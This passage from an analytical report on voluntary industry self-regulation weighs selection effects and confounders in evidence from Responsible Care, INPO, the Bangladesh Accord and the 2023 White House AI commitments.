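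Selection effects weaken these conclusions considerably, partly because of when programmes begin. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy. Responsible Care, INPO and the Bangladesh Accord all followed disasters, when governments, insurers and customers were already demanding change. Serious accidents are also rare, so the years after a disaster usually look better whatever the industry does.

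Comparisons between members and non-members can also mislead because firms choose whether to join. Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more than average, which could hide any benefit from the programme. The first AI companies to sign the White House commitments of 2023 may already have had better practices, which could be mistaken for an effect of the commitments. When every firm belongs, as in INPO, there are no non-members to compare.

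The outside threat may also have caused improvements that are credited to the programme. With the NRC watching, utilities might have made many of them without INPO. And the four programmes differ in too many ways to tell which feature mattered most.

The evidence that weak programmes fail is better than the evidence that strong ones succeed. King and Lenox had hundreds of non-members for comparison, while the case for INPO rests largely on what happened to one industry over time. The Gujarat audit experiment avoided the selection problem by choosing plants at random, but it tested how to enforce an existing law, not whether firms keep voluntary commitments.
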